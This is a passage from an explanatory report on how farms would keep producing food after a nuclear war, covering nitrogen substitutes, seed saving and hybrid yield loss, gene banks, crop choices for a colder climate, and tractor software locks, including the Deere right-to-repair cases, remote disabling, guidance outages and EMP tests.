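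Farms could also get some of the nitrogen that now goes to other uses. About 12% of American ammonia goes into explosives, plastics and other products. US plants also ran at around 80% of capacity in 2025, so those that survived could make up for some of the lost production if they had natural gas. But military demand could easily reduce the supply for farms. When a blockade cut Germany off from Chilean saltpetre in the First World War, its Haber–Bosch plants supplied ammonia for munitions, and a government still at war would have the same use for it.

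New fertiliser plants could use renewable electricity to make hydrogen from water instead of natural gas, and companies have proposed several in North America. These plants would still need electricity and high-pressure equipment. Natural nitrates from the Atacama Desert now contribute almost nothing to world supply. Biologists are trying to breed cereals that take nitrogen from the air, as legumes do, but farmers cannot yet sow them. For the first few years, the realistic substitutes would be beans and clover, dung, sewage and better crop rotation.

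Pesticides would be easier to store than fertiliser because farmers need much less of them. A hectare takes about a kilogram of glyphosate but a hundred or more of nitrogen, so a warehouse could hold enough herbicide for a large region. A reserve would mainly keep down the number of weed seeds in the soil for one or two seasons, while a country found the hoes, cultivators and people to weed without herbicide.

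## Where would the next season's seed come from?

Seed is the one major input that a farm can produce for itself. Part of any harvest of wheat, rice, beans or maize will sprout if farmers keep it dry and sow it in time. How well the new crop yields depends on how the variety was bred, and maize and many vegetables are bred differently from most other staples.

### Who buys seed and who saves it

The OECD's *Concentration in Seed Markets* (2018) has the best worldwide figures. In 2016 saved seed made up less than 10% of the seed that farmers used in North America, but more than 60% in the developing regions of Asia and in the Middle East and Africa. The share ranged from almost nothing for sugar beet to more than 60% for rice, potatoes, and wheat and barley. These percentages are shares of value, with saved seed priced at each country's average seed price. Countries where seed is expensive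 therefore have more weight in the totals, and farmers there buy most of their seed, so the share of the world's fields sown with saved seed is probably higher than these percentages.

Maize had the largest share of the commercial seed market in 2014, almost 40% of about $52 billion. In rich countries nearly every maize grower buys new hybrid seed each year. Soybeans made up another 14% of the market. They breed true, so farmers could easily save their seed, but 77% of the world's soybean area in 2017 was planted with genetically modified varieties, and the companies that sell these usually forbid farmers to save seed.

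Wheat growers in rich countries both buy seed and save their own. Seed World's *Comparing Canada to the World* (2023) reports that the use of certified seed, which inspectors have checked for variety and quality, is high in the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and Uruguay and lower in North America. Seed World reported elsewhere that certified seed makes up only a little over half of wheat seed even in Britain, and nearly half in Germany. Swedish farmers are unusual in saving only 6% of their seed, according to Seed World's *Worldwide Seed Royalty Collection Efficiencies*. Plenty of people in a wheat district in Canada or Germany would know how to save seed and own the equipment to clean it, but very few in a maize district in Iowa would.

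Smallholders get little of their seed from companies. McGuire and Sperling (2015), in *Seed systems smallholder farmers use*, surveyed 2,592 households in five African countries and Haiti and recorded where each got the seed for its three main crops. About 90% of the seed came from outside the formal seed trade. Local markets supplied 51%, seed the farmers had saved made up about a third, and shops that sell company seed supplied 2.4%. The sites don't represent the whole developing world, and the shops supplied a larger share of the seed for maize than for most crops.

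These farmers would be little affected if the seed companies closed, but they still depend on trade. They paid cash for 55% of their seed, and much of what they bought was ordinary grain that looked good enough to sow. In a famine, they would have to compete for that grain with people who wanted to eat it.

### Why saved hybrid seed yields less

To make a hybrid, breeders first pollinate maize plants with their own pollen for several generations, until the plants of each line are nearly identical. This inbreeding weakens the plants, because each ends up with two copies of the same harmful gene variants. Crossing two unrelated lines restores the vigour, because at many points in the genome a good copy from one parent makes up for a harmful copy from the other.

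When the hybrid plants pollinate one another, each seed draws its two copies of a gene at random from the original lines. If n lines contributed equally, both copies come from the same line 1/n of the time, and at that gene the plant is as inbred as the line was. The next crop therefore loses 1/n of the hybrid's advantage over its parents. The geneticist Sewall Wright put this into a formula in 1922:

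F₂ = F₁ − (F₁ − P)/n

F₁ is the yield of the hybrid, F₂ the yield from its saved seed, P the average yield of the inbred parents and n the number of those parents. Suppose a hybrid yields 10 tonnes per hectare and its two parents average 3. The hybrid's advantage over its parents is 7 tonnes. Its saved seed loses half of that advantage, so the next crop yields 6.5 tonnes.

The Wisconsin maize breeder N. P. Neal published trials in 1935 that fit the formula well. His two-parent hybrids yielded about 63 bushels an acre and their parents about 24, so the formula predicts 43 from saved seed. The crop grown from that seed yielded 44. The table compares the losses he measured with those the formula gives for the 10-tonne example.

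| Type of hybrid | Inbred parents | Predicted yield from saved seed, tonnes per hectare | Predicted loss | Loss in Neal's trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single cross | 2 | 6.5 | 35% | 30% |
| Three-way cross | 3 | 7.7 | 23% | 23% |
| Double cross | 4 | 8.3 | 18% | 16% |

The formula is only approximate for three-way crosses, because one parent contributes half the genes. Most American maize is now single-cross, the type that loses the most yield when its seed is replanted. But inbred lines are much more productive than they were in the 1930s, which reduces the loss. If the parents in the example yielded 5 tonnes instead of 3, the loss would be 25%.

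The loss happens only once, because the plants become no more inbred after the first round of random pollination, as long as the farmer saves seed from a few hundred of them. Neal's third generation yielded as much as his second. A farmer could also improve the crop slowly by saving seed from the best ears. But the plants would vary in height and ripen at different times, which makes machine harvesting harder.

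The same fields would also be short of nitrogen. Heavily fertilised maize land might lose about half its yield by the second harvest without fertiliser, and saved seed could cut the remainder by 35%. If both losses applied in full, a 10-tonne crop would fall to a little over 3 tonnes. The actual yield could be somewhat higher, because a crop short of nitrogen can't use all of a hybrid's vigour and so would lose less without it.

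Much of China's rice is also hybrid, but rice hybrids outyield their parents by a smaller margin than maize hybrids do, so the formula gives a smaller loss. Hybrid carrots, onions and cabbages can be worse than maize for saving seed. Breeders often make them with plants that produce no pollen, and don't need to restore fertility in the hybrid because people eat the root, bulb or leaf. Such hybrids will set seed only if another variety nearby supplies pollen.

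A country could also keep making its own hybrid maize seed. Workers sow the two parent lines in alternating strips and pull the tassels off one of them, so that only the other can pollinate it. Even if the seed parent yields just 3 tonnes per hectare, one hectare of the seed field produces enough seed to plant well over 100 hectares of farmland. The work needs little fuel but many workers. It also needs stocks of both parent lines, which seed companies guard closely.

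### Patents, licences and "terminator" seed

The law forbids many farmers to save seed that would grow well. Vernon Bowman, an Indiana farmer, bought soybeans from a grain elevator, where most people buy them for feed, then planted them and sprayed the field with glyphosate. Most of the plants survived because most of his neighbours grew resistant varieties. He saved seed from the survivors and grew eight crops this way. In *Bowman v. Monsanto* (2013), the US Supreme Court ruled that he had infringed Monsanto's patent.

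European law lets farmers save seed of many protected varieties if they pay the breeder. Euroseeds, the European seed industry's association, argued in *Position Farm Saved Seed* (2011) that court rulings had made this right to payment practically unenforceable, because breeders could not find out who was saving seed. In a famine a government could suspend the rules, and few farmers would wait for it to act before saving seed.

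No company has ever sold "terminator" seed, the source of the common belief that modern seed is sterile by design. Critics gave that name to a technology that the US Department of Agriculture and the cotton-seed company Delta and Pine Land patented in 1998. The company would have treated seed with a chemical trigger before selling it. The crop would then have grown normally, but its own seeds would have made a toxin late in their development and failed to sprout. Monsanto promised in 1999 not to commercialise the technology, and in 2000 the countries in the Convention on Biological Diversity recommended against approving it for field testing.

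The harm from seed law comes before a war, when it discourages farmers from saving seed. Farmers who have always bought seed may lack seed-cleaning equipment and suitable storage, and may not know which grain to keep.

### How much grain to hold back

Farmers sow far more wheat than maize per hectare by weight, and harvest far less for each kilogram sown. According to the USDA Economic Research Service, American farmers sowed an average of 24,100 maize kernels per acre in 1988 and 1989, or about 60,000 per hectare. At 0.3 grams a kernel, that is 18 kilograms per hectare. The table uses this figure for maize and typical sowing rates for the other crops.

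| Crop | Seed sown, kg per hectare | Share of a good harvest needed as seed | Share of a poor harvest needed as seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maize | 18 | 0.2% of 10 tonnes | 0.6% of 3 tonnes |
| Soybean | 70 | 2.3% of 3 tonnes | 4.7% of 1.5 tonnes |
| Wheat | 180 | 2.3% of 8 tonnes | 9% of 2 tonnes |
| Potato | 2,500 | 6% of 40 tonnes | 17% of 15 tonnes |

These are minimum amounts. If cleaning removes 15% of the grain and only 80% of the rest sprouts, the farmer has to keep about 50% more.

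The wheat and soybeans already in silos are in effect a national seed reserve. Stored maize could also be planted, but it would yield less, because grain from a field of hybrid maize is the second-generation seed that Wright's formula describes. The main danger is heat, because many farms dry maize for the feed market at temperatures that kill the germ. Anyone can check whether the grain will still sprout by laying 100 kernels on a damp cloth for a week and counting the sprouts.

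Some regions would want a variety that exists only in small amounts, such as an open-pollinated maize, whose saved seed gives plants much like the parents. The area it can cover grows each season by a constant factor, which is the usable seed from a hectare divided by the seed needed to sow one. If such a maize yields 3 tonnes per hectare, half the grain is good enough to sow, and sowing a hectare takes about 18 kg, each hectare supplies seed for 83 hectares the next season. One tonne of seed would sow 56 hectares in the first season, and the saved seed could sow 4,600 in the second, 390,000 in the third and 32 million in the fourth, which is most of the maize area of the United States.

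Wheat takes longer. With a good yield of 8 tonnes per hectare and half the grain usable as seed, each hectare produces enough to sow 22 more, and a tonne of seed takes four seasons to multiply into enough for a million hectares. With a yield of 2 tonnes, it takes about seven. Growers can speed this up by sowing thinly, so that each plant has more room and makes more grain. In peacetime they also gain a season by growing seed in the other hemisphere during winter, but a war might prevent this.

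Carrots, onions, cabbages, beet and parsnips are biennial, so they flower and set seed in their second year, after a winter. People who want seed have to leave some of the vegetables uneaten through that winter.

### Where the supply could fail

As with fertiliser, the timing of a war would determine how soon farmers ran short of seed. American companies harvest hybrid maize seed in autumn, clean and bag it over the winter and deliver it before sowing. If war began in February, much of the seed for that spring would already be in warehouses or on farms. The shortage would come a year later, unless somebody had sown the parent lines that summer.

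International trade supplies only about a fifth of commercial seed by value, but a few countries dominate that trade. According to OECD figures for 2015, France, the United States and Germany accounted for 40% of field-crop seed exports, and the Netherlands, the United States and France for more than 60% of vegetable seed exports. All four countries belong to NATO. Seed can also cross borders more than once during production. Hungary imports the parent seed for hybrid maize and sunflower, makes the crosses and sends the resulting seed back to France and the United States. Dutch companies have vegetable seed grown in many countries and do the final processing in the Netherlands.

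New Zealand grows about half of the world's carrot seed, an industry manager says in 1News' *NZ's world-leading seed industry just keeps growing* (2023), and Farmers Weekly gives a similar share for hybrid radish and beet. Most of the crop comes from the Canterbury plains. But the growers work largely to order, and Scoop's *Good news in seed export growth* describes how northern-hemisphere companies, mostly European, send them scarce and valuable stock seed to multiply and return. Without new stock seed, the business would stop once the crops already in the ground were harvested.

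New Zealand imports seed for many of the vegetables it eats, and *Nuclear War Impacts on Distant, Non-Combatant Countries* (Green, 2024) lists the loss of that seed among the shortages that would follow a nuclear war in the Northern Hemisphere. A few New Zealanders saw the danger in 1986, when fallout from Chernobyl drifted over the European farms that then supplied nearly all the country's seed. One of them, Kay Baxter, told the NZ Herald that she had never heard of seed saving but "just knew I had to do it". The institute she founded now keeps more than 800 heritage vegetable varieties and regrows at least a third of its seed every year to keep it alive.

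Stored seed dies faster in heat and damp. A common rule of thumb is that its life doubles with each percentage point of moisture removed and with each 5 °C of cooling. Dry wheat keeps for several years in an ordinary barn in a cool country. Onion and parsnip seed often fails after a year or two, and soybeans can lose most of their germination in one hot, humid season. A power cut would therefore do little harm to a wheat farmer's seed in Scotland, but it could ruin a warehouse of soybean or vegetable seed in the tropics.

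Farmers could clean seed with sieves and a steady breeze, which remove chaff and most weed seeds, though slowly. Replacing the fungicides on commercial seed would be harder, because several wheat diseases spread on or inside the grain. Before these fungicides existed, farmers controlled some of those diseases with hot water or brine.

Hungry people may also eat the seed. At 1,911 kilocalories a day, the ration in the famine estimates of Xia and colleagues, 180 kilograms of wheat would keep one person alive for about ten months. Sown on a hectare that yields only 2 tonnes, it would feed more than nine people for a year, but a family that has run out of food can't wait for the harvest. During the siege of Leningrad, several scientists at the city's plant institute did starve to death rather than eat the seeds they were guarding. But McGuire and Sperling doubt that smallholders in general put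 seed saving first in hard times, because farmers in their survey, most of whom lived with chronic stress, got only a third of their seed from their own stores.

Eating commercial seed can be fatal because of the chemicals on it. In 1971 Iraq imported wheat and barley seed coated with a mercury fungicide. Much of it reached farmers after they had finished sowing, and many families baked it into bread. *Methylmercury Poisoning in Iraq* (Bakir, Damluji and colleagues, 1973) reports 6,530 hospital admissions and 459 deaths.

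Modern varieties might also be poorly suited to low-input farming. According to *Importance of Landraces in Cereal Breeding for Stress Tolerance*, breeding for intensive farming has drawn on a narrow range of plants and lost potentially useful traits that landraces (traditional local varieties) still carry. Short-strawed wheat, for example, shades out fewer weeds than taller wheat. But at Broadbalk a modern variety grown without nitrogen did no worse than its nineteenth-century predecessors, so a farmer who has modern wheat seed would probably do better to sow it than to look for an old variety.

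### What gene banks can supply

Gene banks store samples of crop varieties in the cold so that breeders can use them later. The best known is the Svalbard Global Seed Vault, which opened in 2008 inside a mountain on a Norwegian island in the Arctic. It holds duplicates of more than a million seed samples from other gene banks at −18 °C, and the permafrost would keep them frozen for a long time if the power failed. Depositors still own their seed, and only they can withdraw it. The NZ Herald reported that New Zealand's AgResearch institute has sent seed of forage plants, herbs and legumes there in case war, disease or disaster destroys its own collection.

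Seed from the Svalbard vault has already replaced a collection lost to war. When fighting cut off the gene bank of ICARDA, a research centre for dryland farming, near Aleppo in Syria, its staff began withdrawing their duplicates from the vault in 2015. They grew them in Lebanon and Morocco and later returned fresh seed to Svalbard. The work took years, even though the staff had expertise, land, money and a working world economy to draw on.

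The Svalbard seed vault could not supply enough seed for the next season. A typical sample has about 500 seeds, enough at normal density to sow 84 square metres of maize or a little over one square metre of wheat. With the multiplication factors above, a sample of maize would take five seasons to cover a million hectares, and a sample of wheat about eight, even with good yields. Someone would also have to reach the Arctic and know which samples to ask for. Most of the samples are landraces, wild relatives and older varieties, and companies keep the parents of their current hybrids in their own stores.

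National gene banks and plant breeders hold larger samples and know more about them. Over a decade, their collections could restore crops a country had lost or provide genes for new varieties. For the first few years, the stocks in silos, barns and seed merchants' warehouses would matter much more.

### Seed for a colder world

Farmers with plenty of seed might still have the wrong varieties for a nuclear winter. Each maize variety needs a certain amount of warmth to ripen. Farmers measure this in degree-days, by adding up the number of degrees by which each day's average temperature exceeds 10 °C over the season. A long-season variety in the American Corn Belt needs about 1,500 degree-days. Cooling of 3 °C over a 150-day summer would remove up to 450, and an early frost could then kill the crop before it filled its grain. A faster-ripening variety yields less in a normal year but would have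 a better chance of ripening.

Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting agriculture to climate catastrophes*, estimated how much such a switch would help. They used the Cycles crop model to simulate maize at 38,572 locations after six wars that put between 5 and 150 Tg of soot into the stratosphere. World maize production fell by 7% in the mildest case and 80% in the worst, and took 7 to 12 years to recover. The soot and fireballs would also destroy ozone, and the resulting ultraviolet damage, which would peak six to eight years after the war, could cut production by another 7%.

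When farmers in the model changed varieties to follow the temperature, they produced 10% more over the recovery period than farmers who did not. That is a modest gain. If it also applied at the bottom of the worst winter, it would raise production from 20% of normal to 22%. In milder cases 10% of the world's maize is a great deal of food, but farmers would need the right seed each year as the climate first cooled and then warmed again. The researchers warn that seed could become the bottleneck and that their study and earlier ones might therefore underestimate the losses. (Moersdorf and colleagues left improved varieties out of their global model for lack of data, and they expect the same kind of error.)

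Shi and colleagues propose "Agricultural Resilience Kits", packages of seed and technology suited to a particular region and climate, for farmers to use until supply chains recover. The kits would contain quick-maturing varieties for cool conditions, according to Mulhollem's *Simulating the unthinkable*, a Penn State announcement of the research. Shi thought internationally coordinated planning for the kits was unlikely.

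The size of the reserve depends on how long farmers could wait for seed. The world grows roughly 200 million hectares of maize, so one full sowing would take about 3.6 million tonnes of seed, nearly as much as all the seed of every crop traded internationally in 2015. A reserve of open-pollinated seed for multiplication could be much smaller, about 43,000 tonnes, but farmers would lose a season multiplying it. In a bad nuclear winter that season might produce hardly any grain, so growers would need to multiply the seed in the warmest places available. The reserve would also need regular replacement, and somebody would have to pay for it even if the seed were never used.

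Landraces would not solve the problem either. *Maladaptation in cereal crop landraces following a soot-producing climate catastrophe* used genetic markers and a crop model to estimate how well existing landraces of barley, maize, rice and sorghum would fit the climate after wars of different sizes. The fit was worst where the climate changed most. The best match for a place often grew far away or in another country, so farmers would need the trade that the war had cut to get its seed.

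Where the summer became too cold for any maize, farmers would have to plant other crops. Switching a million hectares from maize to wheat would take 180,000 tonnes of wheat seed, ten times the weight of the maize seed it replaced.

New Zealand has the most detailed published plan for such a change. In *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply*, Wilson, Payne and Boyd (2023) started from a ranking of crops by the temperatures at which frost damages them. Maize and potato leaves are damaged between 0 and −2 °C, carrots and onions between −4 and −7 °C, and winter wheat only between −10 and −15 °C. They then calculated which frost-resistant crops would give the country's 5.1 million people enough energy and protein from the least land. The best mix was 97% wheat and 3% carrots, which would need 116,000 hectares in a normal climate and 297,000 hectares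 if a 150 Tg winter cut yields by 61%. The larger area is less than half of the country's cropland.

New Zealand's current frost-resistant crops would leave a 26% shortfall in food energy with no nuclear winter and 71% in the worst one. The country grew 43,500 hectares of wheat in 2021 and would need about 287,000 in the worst case. Sowing that area at 180 kilograms per hectare would take 52,000 tonnes of seed, or 12% of a normal national wheat harvest. New Zealand could therefore supply its own wheat seed if officials set it aside before millers and livestock farmers used it. The plan's yield estimates are weaker, because they start from today's 9.9 tonnes per hectare, which depends on imported fertiliser, pesticides and diesel.

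Wilson and colleagues suggest that the government find out which critical crops rely on imported seed and consider stockpiling enough for one growing season. Farmers could then save seed from the first harvest and need no more imports. That would work well for wheat, oats and peas. For vegetables usually grown from hybrid seed, the stockpile would have to contain open-pollinated varieties instead, and for biennials such as carrots it would have to hold enough seed for two years.

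City gardens would need seed too. Boyd and Wilson (2025), in *Resilience to abrupt global catastrophic risks disrupting trade*, found that the lawns, parks and sports fields of Palmerston North could feed about a fifth of the city's 91,800 people, and that peas were the best crop for this in a normal climate. They note that the city would need enough seed for the first planting and people who know how to save more. Feeding a fifth of the city would take about 550 hectares of peas, which at a typical sowing rate of 200 kilograms per hectare would require 110 tonnes of seed.

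## Could software locks and failed electronics stop tractors?

A large mechanised farm cannot sow its seed without a tractor to pull the drill. Tractors start and run without any contact with their manufacturer, and many work in fields with no phone signal. But many repairs on modern tractors end with a step that only the manufacturer's software can perform, so a farmer with a sound engine and the right spare part might still be unable to restore the tractor to full power.

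### Inside a computerised tractor

In an old tractor, a lever pulls a cable or opens a valve. In a new one, the lever sends a signal to a small computer, called an electronic control unit or controller, which moves the valve. One controller meters fuel into the engine, and others run the gearbox, the hydraulics and the implement behind the tractor. The controllers exchange messages over shared wiring.

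Each controller checks whether its sensors' readings are plausible and, if one is not, stores a fault code identifying the component and the kind of failure. For a small fault, the driver only sees a warning. If the fault could damage the engine or make it pollute more, the software also cuts the engine's power, a state known as limp mode.

Limp mode often starts with the exhaust. Diesel engines burn hot enough to make nitrogen oxides (NOx), which pollute the air. Many large tractors built since the early 2010s remove them by selective catalytic reduction. A controller sprays a urea solution, diesel exhaust fluid, into the hot exhaust, where the urea breaks down into ammonia. The ammonia then reacts with the nitrogen oxides over a catalyst:

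4NO + 4NH₃ + O₂ → 4N₂ + 6H₂O

Sensors measure the NOx to check that this is working. Regulators wanted to ensure drivers kept the tank filled, so manufacturers programmed the engine to lose power in stages if the fluid runs out or the system fails. The last stage, the "final inducement", leaves the tractor almost useless for field work.

A replacement controller also has to be paired with the tractor. It may arrive blank or with settings for a different model, and it may not work at all until someone loads the software for that particular tractor and calibrates it. The same applies to a used controller taken from a scrapped machine.

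### One failed sensor, from fault to repair

Suppose a NOx sensor fails on a recent John Deere tractor whose owner has the company's current repair tool, Operations Center PRO Service. The table shows what each step of the repair requires.

| Step | Maker's software tool | Login | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller stores a fault code and warns the driver | No | No | No |
| Software cuts power in stages | No | No | No |
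| Farmer reads the code in full | Yes | Yes | Not if the machine's data is already downloaded |
| Farmer looks up the tests and wiring diagram | Yes, or a paper manual | Yes | Not if already downloaded |
| Farmer unbolts the old sensor and fits a new one | No | No | No |
| Farmer loads software, if the new part needs it | Yes | Yes | Not if already downloaded |
| Farmer tests the new sensor | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
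| Farmer clears the code and lifts the final power cut | Yes | Yes | Unclear |

The physical repair is one of the eight steps and needs only the part and some spanners. Until recently, a farmer would have needed a dealer for some of the other steps. John Deere's earlier product for customers lacked software updates, remote functions and the fixes that the company's technical centre writes for dealers, according to its *Enhancing Self-Repair Tools*. PRO Service, released in 2025, does much more, but in June 2026 John Deere still listed the exhaust system override among the things an owner could not do with it. By August the company had added a temporary override for use during repairs, as Martin (2026) reports in *New John Deere Tools Give Farmers More Repair Control*.

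Setting up the tool takes some time even in peacetime. CropLife's *Smarter Repairs, Less Downtime* tells owners to create an account, sign an agreement to share machine data, register each tractor by serial number and buy a licence, which can take two business days to activate. A licence costs about $195 a year per machine, or $5,995 for an independent repair shop. John Deere's *Operations Center PRO Service (Annual License)* says the owner may also need an interface kit to connect a laptop to the tractor. The setup is not hard, and it is inexpensive compared with a tractor, but a farmer who had not done it before a war might not be able to do it afterwards.

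### The lawsuits against Deere

Deere, the largest maker of farm equipment in the United States, has faced disputes over its repair rules for years. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, sued the company in January 2025, and five states were plaintiffs by February. The FTC's *Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that Deere gave its full repair tool only to authorised dealers and sold everyone else an inferior one. It quotes a Deere employee who expected the customer tool to cost too much for nearly everyone, "but then we can't be accused of not making it available". According to the complaint, farmers without the full tool had to wait for a dealer and pay the dealer's prices, even during planting or harvest.

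Deere called the FTC's suit a "flagrant misrepresentation of the facts" (Lincoln Daily News, *FTC sues Deere & Co. for monopolizing farm-equipment repair market*). In its formal answer, Deere & Company (2025) admitted that controllers perform many functions and that some repairs use its software, but denied breaking any law and said many farmers repair their own machines. It also argued that it could not monopolise repair services because independent dealers provide them (Raza, 2026, *John Deere owners will get the right to repair their own equipment*).

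Deere has defended its restrictions on environmental, safety and intellectual-property grounds. A person who can reprogram an engine can switch off its pollution controls, bad software in a steering or brake controller could kill someone, and the code is valuable to competitors. The FTC called these arguments a pretext, because Deere allows more repair in other countries and truck makers do so in the United States. It quoted a dealer who described environmental compliance as "the magic bullet to kill Right to Repair Legislation". Deere replied that such quotations were taken out of context.

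The safety argument has some merit, but it mainly supports making sure that people load the correct software, which an owner can do as well as a dealer. The environmental argument would matter little in a famine.

In April 2026, Deere agreed to pay $99 million to settle farmers' own class action. DTN's *Deere Settles Repair Lawsuit for $99M* (2026) reports that an economist working for the farmers estimated that Deere's conduct led to overcharges of $190 million to $387.3 million. The class has more than 200,000 members and covers repairs bought over about eight years, so the overcharge comes to roughly $950 to $1,900 per member. In peacetime, the locks mostly raise farmers' repair bills and delay their work. The cases did not require anyone to estimate how many tractors would stop permanently if the dealers disappeared.

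404 Media's *Farmers Finally Get a John Deere Right to Repair Agreement* reported that each farmer would get about $395 after legal fees, and quoted critics who thought the repair promises were too weak. One of the lead plaintiffs formally objected. Western Ag Network's *John Deere $99 Million Right-to-Repair Settlement Moves Toward Approval* (2026) reports that the two sides have since agreed that the settlement covers the same repair tools as the FTC's, which answers part of the criticism. The judge will hold a fairness hearing on 19 January 2027.

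### What the July 2026 settlement covers

The FTC and the states settled with Deere on 8 July 2026. The terms are in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026), which the parties drafted for the judge to sign. The FTC still listed the case as pending in late July, but Deere had promised to comply in the meantime. The order would last ten years from the day the judge enters it.

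The order requires Deere to offer owners and independent repairers the same repair tools that it gives its dealers, on "fair and reasonable terms". Whether farmers can afford the tools is one factor in judging the price. In *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2026) presents this as a guard against tools that are available only in theory. The order covers past, current and future machines, and Deere must offer farmers any new repair tool once more than half of its American dealerships have it.

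An appendix lists 27 functions, including reading and clearing fault codes, testing NOx sensors, replacing and reprogramming controllers, and resetting an electronic lock or immobiliser that prevents a repair. According to the Michigan Attorney General's *AG Nessel Secures Settlement with Deere & Company* (2026), farmers will be able to pair new electronic parts and restart a machine that an emissions fault has put into limp mode.

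The order gives rights only to independent repairers in the United States and to people who own or lease machines there. It also makes an exception for one unnamed company whose engines Deere uses in a few models. Deere must try to get that company's permission but does not have to succeed. In June 2026, Deere's list of controllers that its tool could not reprogram included those in several forage harvesters, as well as in some planters and air seeders built between 2004 and 2021. The order set a deadline of 1 August for the planters and seeders.

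Deere's vice-president for customer support said the deal would put farmers first while preserving "equipment safety and innovation", AgWeb's *FTC Orders John Deere Provide Repair Software and Diagnostic Tools to Farmers* reported. The National Farmers Union welcomed the deal but still wants a permanent national law that covers every brand, according to Farm Policy News' *FTC Settlement Secures Right to Repair for Farmers*. Colorado has had a right-to-repair law for farm equipment since 2023. Elsewhere in the country, a farmer who bypasses a software lock without permission may be committing an offence, according to EFF, a digital-rights group.

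### Would the tools work without Deere's servers?

A legal right to repair would help little after a war if the repair tool had to contact a server that had no power. The functions listed in the order include a login check to confirm who the user is and whether they may see a particular machine's details. Deere must also provide reprogramming and diagnosis in "offline mode" by 31 December 2026, but the order does not define offline mode or set how long the tool must keep working between connections.

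Deere already lets owners access diagnostic data offline for machines whose details they have downloaded beforehand. Owners can also load controller software on to a laptop in advance and install it later, according to *john deere operations center pro service*, a page from the dealer AgPro. In both cases the farmer has to prepare while the network is up. Downloading today's updates for one tractor will not provide the software for a controller that fails on another tractor two years later.

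The licence also lasts only a year. If the software checks the date, every copy would stop working within twelve months of its last renewal. It would stop sooner if it needs a fresh login more often than that. On a cautious reading, a well-prepared American farm could do most software repairs for some months after losing contact with Deere, while an unprepared one could do almost none.

Dealers could be the best reserve of repair capacity. Deere's network had 1,557 locations in the United States and Canada in 2023, many of them in country towns that nobody would have a reason to bomb. They have trained technicians, parts and laptops with the full repair tool. The United States has at least 1.8 million Deere machines, or more than 1,100 for each location, a workload dealers might manage if only a small share broke down each month. It therefore matters at least as much whether dealers' laptops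 would keep working without the company's servers as whether farmers' laptops would.

Farmers outside the United States, who would have no rights under the order, could be worse off. Deere has its headquarters in Illinois, so a grain grower in Australia or Argentina could lose the company's servers, technical support and spare parts in the same week, even if the local grid and phone network were still running.

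A government could remove most of this risk cheaply by requiring manufacturers to store a login-free copy of their repair software in each country where they sell machines, for release in an emergency. Security researchers have also broken into tractor displays, and some farmers already use unofficial repair software. But unofficial software does not cover every model, and a mistake can ruin a controller that nobody can replace.

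### Machines disabled from a distance

In the spring of 2022 Russian soldiers took 27 machines, worth nearly $5 million, from a Deere dealership in occupied Melitopol, in southern Ukraine. CNN reported that the thieves moved some of the machines more than 1,100 kilometres to Chechnya, where they found that the combine harvesters had been locked remotely and could not be used. The dealership had tracked the journey by GPS. According to CNN's source, the thieves were looking for someone to bypass the lock, and could still have sold the machines for parts.

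The theft shows that a modern combine can be disabled remotely, at least for a while. The writer Cory Doctorow argued at the time that anyone who broke into the manufacturer's systems could disable farmers' machines in the same way. A government at war could also order a company to disable machines in enemy territory. Either attack would have to happen while the phone network still worked, because the machines have to receive the command. The worst case would be a cyber-attack that locked machines in the hours before missiles destroyed the means of unlocking them. There is no sign that anyone has tried this, and it would affect only machines with a modem.

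### Losing guidance is not losing the engine

Many tractors steer themselves by satellite. Ordinary satellite positioning is accurate to a few metres, which is too coarse for sowing in rows, so the receiver also uses a stream of corrections from another satellite or a base station on the ground. These reduce the error to a few centimetres.

In April 2023, a communications satellite that carried positioning corrections for Australia and New Zealand failed in the middle of sowing. Tractors across the region lost automatic steering, although their engines still worked. The service returned within days. In the meantime, some farmers steered by hand, while others waited because their equipment no longer had the marker arms that scratch a line in the soil for the driver to follow.

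The solar storm of May 2024 did similar harm in the United States, at peak planting time for maize. It disturbed the upper atmosphere, which bends and delays satellite signals, so the corrections no longer matched conditions in the field. One Deere dealer in the Midwest warned that rows planted during the storm might not be where the machines' guidance later placed them, making it harder to spray or harvest without crushing plants. Terry Griffin, an agricultural economist at Kansas State University, told NASA that affected farms lost about $17,000 each on average.

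Steering by hand wastes a few per cent of fuel, seed and time. For example, a driver who overlaps each pass of a 12-metre drill by half a metre to avoid leaving gaps needs about 4% more passes, fuel and seed. Working at night becomes difficult, and automatic control of fertiliser rates may stop. Losing that control would matter more when fertiliser was scarce, but farmers could set one low rate for the whole field.

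After a nuclear war, guidance could be out for much longer than in 2023 or 2024. Explosions above the atmosphere could disturb the signals and damage satellites, and the American GPS satellites need regular updates from ground stations to stay accurate. Even if guidance never returned, farmers could steer by eye, as they did in the 1990s, when harvests in rich countries were already large.

### Tests of vehicles under electromagnetic pulse

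The early pulse from a high-altitude nuclear explosion can damage electronics directly, so a tractor with many electronic controllers may be vulnerable. The best public evidence comes from tests on cars and lorries. The EMP Commission, a panel set up by the US Congress, reported in 2008 on 37 cars built between 1986 and 2002 and 18 lorries built between 1991 and 2003. Testers exposed them to a simulated pulse and raised the field in steps, up to about 50 kilovolts per metre, a common planning figure for the worst pulse at ground level.

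| Result with the engine running | Cars (37) | Lorries (18) |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | 8 | 5 |
| Minor fault, such as blinking lights | 25 | 10 |
| Engine stopped | 3 | 3 |
| Dashboard electronics damaged | 1 | 0 |

The three cars stopped at around 30 kilovolts per metre or more, and their drivers could have restarted them. Two of the lorries restarted immediately and the third needed a tow to a garage. No vehicle was affected if its engine was off during the pulse. That is encouraging for farms, because a combine stands idle for most of the year and even a busy tractor is off at night.

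The tests covered only 55 vehicles, too few to rule out a damage rate of several per cent. Peter Pry, who worked for the commission, later wrote that the vehicles were on loan and that testers generally stopped at the first malfunction, so the results are better evidence about stalling than about permanent damage. The vehicles are also old now, and a 2026 tractor has far more controllers than a 1995 car. The long cables between a tractor and its planter pick up more of the pulse than short ones, so a tractor hitched to an implement could do worse than a car, though one parked unhitched in a metal shed might do better.

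A reasonable guess from these results is that a strong pulse would permanently disable a few per cent of farm machines, mostly ones that were running at the time. This would be a minor problem for an otherwise undamaged country, but after a war it would increase demand for replacement controllers and the software to pair them when both were hardest to get.

### How much of the fleet is old enough to be free of locks?

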